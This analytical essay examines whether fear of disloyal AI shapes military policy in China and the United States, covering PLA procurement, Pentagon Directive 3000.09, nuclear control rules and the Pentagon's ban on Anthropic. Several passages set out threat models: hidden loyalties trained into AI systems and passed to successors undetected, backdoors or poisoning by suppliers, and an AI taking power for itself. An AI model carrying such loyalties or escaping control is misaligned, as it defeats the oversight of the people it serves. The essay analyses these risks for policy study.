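What Xu did was less clear-cut than the refusal he is famous for. According to *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian 2026), he told his superiors that the protests were a political matter, that the army should stay out, and that he was unwilling to take part. He then passed the order to his army by telephone. The next day his fellow officers persuaded him to lead the troops after all, and he began issuing instructions. By then Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, had decided to remove him. At his trial, Xu denied that he had refused. He got five years in prison, according to *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen’s protesters*,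 an article in The Economist.

The 38th Group Army went to Beijing without him. Residents blocked its way on 20 May, but Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, went ahead with the crackdown two weeks later. He did so even though seven retired generals and two retired marshals had also asked for a peaceful solution, and the Party's general secretary had declined to enforce martial law.

One general's objection therefore did the leadership very little harm, which weakens the argument that rulers need machines because soldiers can refuse. But the leadership had reason to worry, because news of Xu's objection reached the students almost at once and distracted other commanders, and several more generals like him might have been harder to replace. Torigian thinks hesitation in the army during an emergency is Xi's greatest fear. Xi has told officers that the Party survived 1989 because "not a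 single soldier was swayed by the enemy", an account that omits Xu's objection.

### Doing without the people a ruler needs

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, suggest that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that "a small number of trusted agents" could keep control. They think this could appeal to a regime that fears a coup, but they mention it only in passing in their introduction and give no example of a regime that has done it. Their main argument is that states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will accept riskier automation. Coup fears in Pakistan's and India's nuclear command led to screening, locks and separate storage rather than automation.

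Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop the argument much further in *AI-Enabled Coups*, pointing out that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers who could withhold their help. Once AI can do those people's jobs, a head of government could fill the army and the ministries with systems trained to obey him personally. He could then give an illegal order without depending on anyone who might refuse it. He would not have to automate the whole army first, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out.

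Their other main worry is a hidden loyalty. Someone who helps build a system, such as a company executive or an engineer, could train it to behave normally while secretly serving him. If that system later helps train its successors, it can pass the loyalty on to them. Years later, an army could buy a system with this loyalty from people who don't know about it. This would combine supplier influence with subversion, and ordinary testing would be poor protection against it.

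The proposed safeguards include independent audits and AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. Such a refusal would restore the check that soldiers now provide. A ruler planning a coup would see the refusal as disloyalty and try to have it removed.

A hidden loyalty threatens the ruler too. Instead of thousands of soldiers, he now depends on the few engineers who build and maintain his machines, and he probably cannot judge their work himself. A reader who discussed *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong added that a coup leader would have to trust the AI while having few people to help him control it, which would make it easy for a system with its own aims to take power for itself.

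Suppose a ruler has twenty brigades, and each commander has a 10 percent chance of refusing orders in a crisis. The ruler could instead have one AI system run all twenty. Five engineers have the access to plant a hidden loyalty in that system, and each has a 2 percent chance of doing so. All these chances are independent.

| | Twenty commanders | One AI system, five engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
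| Average share of the force lost | 10% | 9.6% |
| Chance of losing at least one brigade | 88% | 9.6% |
| Chance of losing more than half | Less than one in a million | 9.6% |

The ruler's average loss is almost the same with human commanders as with an AI system. But with commanders he will probably lose a brigade or two, while with the AI system he will lose either none or all of them. He should keep his commanders if he can survive losing two brigades, and prefer the AI system if a single refusal would topple him.

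Real commanders do not act independently. Officers plan coups together, and one refusal may encourage others, so the true chance of losing most of the army is far above one in a million. In 1989 refusal did not spread far enough to matter, but Xi lacks the revolutionary prestige that helped Deng contain it. A ruler may also find five engineers easier to watch than twenty officers with troops, but he would have to trust other engineers to check their work.

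### The Party commands the gun

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese state. Mao Zedong's 1938 rule is that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party. Only the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, can mobilise the army. The commander of each major unit serves alongside a political commissar of equal rank, who usually runs the unit's Party committee and oversees promotions, discipline and political education. The commissar's job includes noticing if the commander wants to disobey.

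The Party is extremely sensitive about this arrangement. Xi blames the Soviet collapse partly on the Soviet Communist Party losing control of its army. Torigian reports that in the 2010s a reform-minded history journal promised the leadership that it would avoid eight subjects, the first of which was whether the army should belong to the state.

Xi has also enforced control by removing senior officers. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, writes that in January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the last two men at the top with much operational experience. Only one of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 was left, a specialist in discipline who had never commanded troops in the field. By one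 estimate, barely a fifth of the armed forces' key leadership posts had permanent holders by August. It is uncertain why Zhang and Liu fell, but they may have clashed with Xi over the pace of military modernisation.

All these controls work on people. A program does not want promotion or fear prison, and a commissar cannot judge its loyalty from its manner. To control it, the Party would have to control the people who train it and the data it learns from. The Party already does some of this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* notes that Party rules put some information off limits to generative AI, which needs large amounts of data.

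Mao's rule requires the army to obey the Party, but any requirement that a person make the decisions must have another source. A machine that did exactly what the chairman ordered would satisfy the rule better than Xu did.

### The commander in the laboratory

In May 2024, a team led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing described an AI commander in a Chinese journal. The program runs at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. It imitates a human commander's experience, habits of thought and personality, including his flaws, and has supreme command in computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA. Chen reports in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that the program is confined to the laboratory and that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. Chen connects the ban to the rule that the Party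 commands the gun.

The program's purpose explains its confinement to the laboratory better than government distrust does. The researchers did not have enough human commanders for their simulations, according to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander*, so they built a substitute. A program designed to play a general in a wargame has no need to leave the laboratory, and there is no known proposal to give it real troops, so the case does not count as restraint.

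The ban on AI leadership also covers only the top of the hierarchy. Chen reports that drones and robotic dogs in forward units are getting more freedom to move and fire, while people keep command at headquarters.

### What Chinese military writers doubt

Chinese specialists have published many of the same doubts about military AI as their American counterparts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Their authors were mostly PLA officers and researchers, defence industry engineers and civilian academics.

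Most of the doubts were about malfunction. The writers complained that nobody can explain why a neural network reaches its conclusions, that systems trained on small datasets fail in new conditions, and that China lacks combat data because it has not fought a war in four decades. One paper noted that the military still keeps some of its data in hard copy.

Many writers also feared subversion. They warned that an enemy could contaminate training data, tamper with algorithms or take control of a system, and that a military might not know whether an enemy was already inside its networks. A few wanted China to make its own advanced chips. The possibility that a system might escape control without an enemy's help came up only briefly, in warnings that people may not be able to control AI completely.

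These articles show that the doubts exist and that military and state journals have published them. They don't show how common the doubts are, because Bresnick chose the 59 articles for discussing obstacles. The writers still favoured military AI. They mostly recommended safeguards and more research, such as networks that keep working after an intrusion, ways to train on small samples, and partnerships with commercial data firms. At least one explicitly urged caution in using the technology.

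Lim extends the evidence to June 2026 with a keyword search of more than 145,000 articles in the PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper. The number of articles stating that a human commander makes the final decision or is responsible for it rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so statements about human control became only slightly more common relative to that coverage.

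The newspaper justifies human command on grounds of accountability, arguing that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Operational language is more than 20 times as common as the language of Party control. Lim cautions against reading too much into that ratio, because defending the commander's role also defends professional officers against rivals, whether algorithms or politicians. If so, some of the insistence on human command comes from officers protecting their own position.

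A warning about loss of control has since come from much closer to the Party leadership, in a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that leading models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had not seen stronger language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence*.

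The essay expresses fear of a machine that is disloyal in the newest sense, meaning that it has aims of its own. But the essay was about international governance and appeared in the month that Xi and President Trump discussed human control of AI, so its editors may have intended it partly for foreign readers. It is also too recent to have affected what the army buys.

### What the army is buying

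The PLA wants to match or surpass the American military by mid-century, and *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as increasingly central to that goal. The most detailed evidence comes from the PLA's requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024.

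Many of the requests were for decision-support systems, which collect information and suggest what to do. Some would scan news and social media to predict unrest or political crises, and at least one would help senior commanders plan a response to major events. Others sought more automation, including a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. The requests do not show which systems worked or entered service.

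The PLA has continued to buy military AI. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) used three years of procurement requests and found that the PLA is developing drone swarms that can identify targets, track them and coordinate attacks. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles and autonomous jets designed to fly alongside piloted ones. Defense One (2025) described a precision-strike system from the weapons maker Norinco as part of a drive for autonomous capabilities that "blur the line between human oversight and machine execution".

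Fear of suppliers has not kept the army from seeking American hardware either. Probasco and colleagues found requests for advanced chips designed by the American companies NVIDIA and AMD, and for Chinese language models trained on American hardware. A military that cared most about avoiding supplier influence would avoid depending on its main rival's companies.

Distrust of officers may be one reason for China's interest in decision support. *China's AI Arsenal* argues that Chinese leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and may be tempted to use these systems as alternatives to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps". But this distrust concerns the officers' ability, which is a reason to give them better advice, whereas doubt about their loyalty would be a reason to take decisions away from them.

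The purges connect the two kinds of distrust, because removing experienced generals on political grounds leaves a less capable command. Lim suspects that Xi is betting on AI to make up for the generals he has removed. That may explain some future purchases but cannot explain how the programme began, because Xi called for faster military use of AI in 2017 and the 9,000 requests predate the fall of Zhang and Liu.

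The army may also be using AI to watch its own people. One request was for "scoring of and early warning about personnel" based on the risky websites they had registered with, including gambling and loan sites that could expose them to blackmail. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether similar requests to monitor mobile phones were aimed at PLA staff or at other people. If the targets are officers, the Party is automating part of the commissar's work without replacing the commander. American coded locks similarly automated restraint while leaving people to fire the weapons.

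### Officers who mislead the machine

Distrust of officers can also make AI advice worse. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report that his unit is ready when it is not. A decision-support system that relies on readiness reports, supply records and exercise results will learn from his exaggerations. Lim notes that targeting and submarine-tracking systems are much less exposed to this problem because they rely mainly on sensors.

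The Soviet Union had this problem with a much simpler program. As Horowitz and colleagues recount, the KGB built a computer model called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when a pre-emptive nuclear strike would be necessary. Intelligence officers tended to send in information that fitted the leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. The program's output then reinforced that belief, so it misled the leaders even though nobody had tampered with it.

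China's leaders know that units falsify reports. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules condemning "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The PLA Daily often writes about the quality of data for AI. But among roughly 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control, Lim found none that connected political pressure on officers with the data that military AI would learn from. Censorship could explain this, since such an article would have to blame Xi's own campaign. Either way, the army cannot openly debate the problem, and a leader who turns to AI because he distrusts his officers may still be relying on the information they report.

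### Which way Party control pushes

Chinese doctrine keeps command with people, and nothing known about Chinese practice at the highest levels contradicts this. This is weak evidence of restraint, because there is no record of the Party or the army rejecting a system that would have taken over command. Xi also has a personal reason to keep the final decision, since he has spent years concentrating military authority in his own hands and would gain little by giving it to software.

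Below that level, Party control seems to favour advisory tools, which let leaders draw on more information and depend less on any one general's judgement without giving the machine authority. An army without commissars would also have reasons to buy these tools, including competence, speed and rivalry with the United States, so it is hard to say how much Party control adds. Drones and other uncrewed weapons are becoming more autonomous despite published doubts about their reliability and security.

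The idea that Xi will replace disloyal officers with obedient machines remains a prediction. The purges have created many vacancies where he could try this, but so far he has left some senior posts empty and filled many others with deputies, acting commanders and lieutenant generals in jobs that normally go to full generals.

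## Official rules that keep people in control of military AI

Xi Jinping has twice agreed with an American president that people should control some part of military AI, with Joe Biden in 2024 and with Donald Trump in 2026. The United States has had its own rules since 2012. These texts often include reasons, so they are an obvious place to look for evidence of whether fear of disloyal machines has kept people in military decisions.

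### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

This does not mean a person must approve each shot, though even officers have thought so. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong".

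The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), relies mainly on review. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they fire only at equipment. This exemption seems to cover missile defences such as Patriot. Drones that home in on a target their pilot has marked, as many in Ukraine do, count as semi-autonomous and also need no senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in an urgent case.

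The 2012 directive was clearly written with subversion in mind. It required weapons to be robust enough to prevent "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the phrase "loss of control" appears about ten times. Its list of possible causes of failure, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive came out, includes enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain as well as coding errors and human mistakes.

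Most of the remedies were safeguards such as testing, anti-tamper devices and information security, but one clause limited automation itself. It barred semi-autonomous armed drones from choosing new targets after losing contact with their operators, although designers could seek senior approval for a drone that did so. The clause includes no reason for the limit, so its drafters may have been thinking of mistakes as much as of enemies. Jamming has pushed Ukraine towards giving drones more freedom when they lose contact.

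### The 2023 revision

The 2023 version drops the lost-contact clause, but it still requires senior review of weapons with an autonomous mode unless an exemption applies. A drone that can pick its own targets when cut off has such a mode. The 2023 version also replaces "loss of control" with eight references to interference by "unauthorized parties".

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original text, reviewed the revision line by line in *Noteworthy* and found that it tightened some rules and loosened others. Autonomous weapons now need limits on where they operate as well as for how long, and a substantially modified weapon needs fresh approval. But testing now only has to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, where it previously had to "ensure" this. Reviewing officials can also request a waiver individually instead of jointly.

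The old exemption for defensive weapons required supervisors to be at the same site, where they could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new exemption also allows supervision over a network. An enemy who jams or breaks into that network could cut off the supervisor, so the revision removed a physical check that would have been useful against subversion.

Breaking Defense reported that experts saw no major new limits on autonomous weapons, even though the text had grown from 15 pages to 24. Under the new definition of failure, the Pentagon wants to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and rules out minimising risk "by never engaging targets". This is the always/never problem applied to conventional weapons. The Pentagon treats subversion as one of many possible causes of an unintended attack, and will accept some of that risk in return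 for a weapon it can use.

The reviewers are not publicly known to have refused anything. The directive may have discouraged people from submitting some proposals, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

### Trump's order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. That deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to have become public by early December.

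The memorandum expresses more concern about disloyal systems than any other American text discussed here. It requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or make material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement covers both subversion and supplier influence. The memorandum also criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and requires a supply chain that nobody can cut off in wartime.

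Yet the same document orders agencies to speed up the adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Its remedies for disloyalty are contract clauses, security testing, more suppliers, and ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The Pentagon's demand that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models has a similar purpose. The document the president signed recorded the fear at the time of the decision, but that fear changed the terms for suppliers and did not return any task to a person.

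A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, used the fear of subversion to argue for caution. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a foreign power might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to kill friendly troops or local civilians. The host country might then restrict American use of its bases or airspace, giving that power a motive to cause the incident. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger.

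Senator Gallego's argument is good. Accident statistics would miss the danger of an enemy deliberately causing a mistake, because the enemy would try to cause it in the country and week where it would do the most political damage. But he asked for safeguards and a slower revision, not a ban on any kind of weapon, and a senator's letter does not bind the Pentagon.

### Nuclear decisions

The framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 listed forbidden uses of AI, including removing a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The language came from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

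The word "informing" extends the rule to steps before the decision, such as judging whether a warning is real. But the rule would allow software to do nearly all of that judging, as long as a person stayed in the process. Even Perimeter had a human in the loop, in the form of officers in a bunker.

Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework and its bar on automating a nuclear launch. The public text of Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex could contain a replacement for the bar. Nothing public suggests that the administration wants to automate a nuclear launch, so the bar probably disappeared as a side effect of rescinding Biden's AI rules.

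In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, and the validation of messages from command authorities. Validation guards against forged orders, so the act at least implicitly addresses subversion. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey and others, would have banned spending on autonomous systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it never became law.

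According to the White House, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The pledge was short, with no stated reason and no means of verification. It covered only the decision, not the warning systems and analysis that would shape it.

### The vote at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico and other countries proposed a UN resolution demanding that, until the world eliminates nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems that use AI. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A broader resolution on military AI passed the same day with five votes against.

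The full Assembly adopted the nuclear resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, says that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan would be among the abstainers.

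The United States, Britain and France had promised in a joint 2022 paper to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and Congress had endorsed much the same principle a year before the vote, so these votes do not imply support for automated launch. RSIS connects the votes to "ongoing concerns about regulating their use of nuclear weapons". Nuclear states rarely welcome outside rules on how they run their arsenals, and the reference to eliminating nuclear weapons may also have put some of them off. These explanations are inferred from the states' general positions, which are weaker evidence than a delegate's stated reason.

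The resolution's supporters were mainly worried that technical problems with AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025), which reprints a Japanese broadcaster's report.

### Geneva and Shenzhen

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the decision does not restrict any weapons in the meantime. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, an article in The Science Diplomat, reports that the delegates left open whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding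 rules.

Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI in a television interview, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his words. He used the administration's term "SI", for super intelligence, and gave three versions:

- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."
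- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

The first version covers every military decision, and the other two cover only major ones. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck might break the first version but would hardly count as a major operation. None of the three requires a human to make the decision, and in the first the machine makes it while the human is merely "involved".

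In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. That is broader than Bessent's versions and just as vague. Voice of America found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. Until there is a text, it is hard to say what either country would have to do differently.

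### Which reasons appear

The most common reasons for human control in these rules are accountability and error. NATO's principles for military AI require that "clear human responsibility shall apply", in a passage quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that a human is always in the loop and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. Escalation comes up mostly in the texts on nuclear weapons, as the risk of accidental nuclear use.

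Disloyalty appears more often than one might expect, but mainly as interference by an enemy.

| Text | Interference by an enemy | Power of a supplier | A system acting on its own | Main response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive, 2012 | Repeatedly | No | As "unanticipated emergent behavior" | Testing, anti-tamper devices, senior review |
| Directive, 2023 | Repeatedly | No | As "unintended behavior" | The same, plus monitoring in service and a way to switch AI off |
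| Trump's memorandum, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Contract terms, more suppliers, testing |
| Gallego's letter, 2026 | Yes | No | No | A slower revision with stronger safeguards |
| Bessent's remarks, 2026 | No | No | As autonomy to avoid | Human involvement in major actions |

Unintended behaviour includes ordinary malfunctions as well as a system pursuing its own aims. The 2026 memorandum comes closest to addressing the second concern when it calls for research on "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. This call suggests a concern that a system might pursue other objectives, but the memorandum does not state it and treats steerability as a research problem to solve while adoption speeds up.

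### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 severely tested these rules. Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, uses AI to help find and prioritise targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. People formally approved the strikes.

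One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

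A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer. Twenty officers reviewing targets in parallel around the clock could have spent nearly half an hour on each, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war. The speed is a reason to suspect shallow review, but confirming that would require the approval records.

Directive 3000.09 probably does not settle how much review was needed. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would not normally cover software that recommends a target to a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this distinction is out of date, and that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Under that definition, much of what Maven does might need senior review even if a person still approves every strike.

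### How a person can stay while the machine decides

Suppose targeting software scans 50,000 objects and proposes 1,000 as targets, and officers reject 50. A person has made the final decision on all 950 strikes. But the software alone ruled out the other 49,000 objects, and it determined the order in which officers saw the 1,000 proposed targets and the evidence they saw for each.

How much the officers add depends on how many mistakes they catch. Say that 100 of the 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Officers with time and a separate source of information might catch 80 of them, while officers in a hurry, looking at the same data the software used, might catch 10. The log would show human approval for every strike in both cases. If a database still lists a school as a military building, the recommendation will look right to an officer who checks it against that database.

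How much a person's approval helps therefore depends on why it is required. A named officer's approval helps a great deal with accountability, even if the officer had no real chance of spotting the mistake, because a court or a commander then knows whom to question. To catch errors, the officer needs time, training and independent information. Guarding against subversion is harder still, because an enemy who has altered the software may have altered the officer's other screens too.

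Rules written mostly to address accountability and error can leave a disloyal machine with much influence, and they also leave room for automation to grow. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the aim is to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

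A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly, delivering "persistent combat power" and "winning the cost exchange", and it does not mention human judgment. The command may still keep people involved in decisions, since many uncrewed weapons have remote pilots and Directive 3000.09 would still apply to it. But unless it hires operators as fast as it buys drones, there will be fewer people to supervise each one.

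## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Under Directive 3000.09, Pentagon officials decide how much autonomy a weapon may have. In early 2026 they excluded a supplier, the AI company Anthropic, which had written its own limit into its contracts. They justified this partly by citing a fear that Anthropic's model, Claude, might stop working or change its behaviour in wartime. Few governments have stated their distrust of an AI system so explicitly in writing.

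### From a contract clause to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 they got a version built for national security work. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a danger. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest account of the dispute, records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

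That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that he thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing law did not address what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand a general rule by requiring every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use".

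Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since they treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

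Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and ordered military contractors to end all business with the company. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for this second order.

Michael wrote a memorandum justifying the designation afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and told him "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

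### The four-page memorandum

Michael's four-page memorandum contains the government's whole rationale. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude, or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model might degrade as the company introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. His fears about Anthropic included both supplier influence, such as withdrawing a product because of how the buyer uses it, and subversion, such as planting a backdoor.

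He based this distrust on Anthropic's behavior. He wrote that the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, become hostile in the press, and asked for an "approval role" in operations. Michael later explained that the last complaint referred to a December 2025 meeting, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

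Finally, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on a small news blog, uses press reports in the court record to identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The contractor was Palantir, whose Maven system American forces later used in Iran. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

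It was reasonable to worry about requiring a phone call. An officer who has to reach a company first depends on a message getting through, as did the troops in General Lemnitzer's objection to coded locks. But Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, so they could not physically stop an officer the way a coded lock stops a weapon. If an officer had ignored them, Claude would not have switched off, and Anthropic would not have known.

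Anthropic supported this with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. The company hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and its role in deployment ends there. The deployed model is static, so it cannot degrade or change by itself. Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. One monitoring tool scores how risky requests are, but it cannot intervene, and the company does not see the scores. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement model. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the replacement on prompts that imitate real tasks, and it goes into use only if the Pentagon approves.

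The government offered no evidence against this account and changed its argument instead. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version before delivering it.

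### Two rulings on two laws

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. She interpreted it as applying to covert acts, not to an open argument over contract terms.

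Lin found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. She concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment. The officials' conduct was strong evidence for this. They had threatened to force the company to provide its services, kept negotiating after calling it hostile, and by April were discussing how agencies could use its new model, Mythos. Pentagon regulations also required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, made the assessment instead. As of August, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic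 blacklist* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case. In April it declined to suspend the designation because it was unwilling to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the "kill switch" and asked about the next version of the model. He told Anthropic's lawyer that AI would be totally different in three months and that everyone knew the Pentagon would need the newer model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

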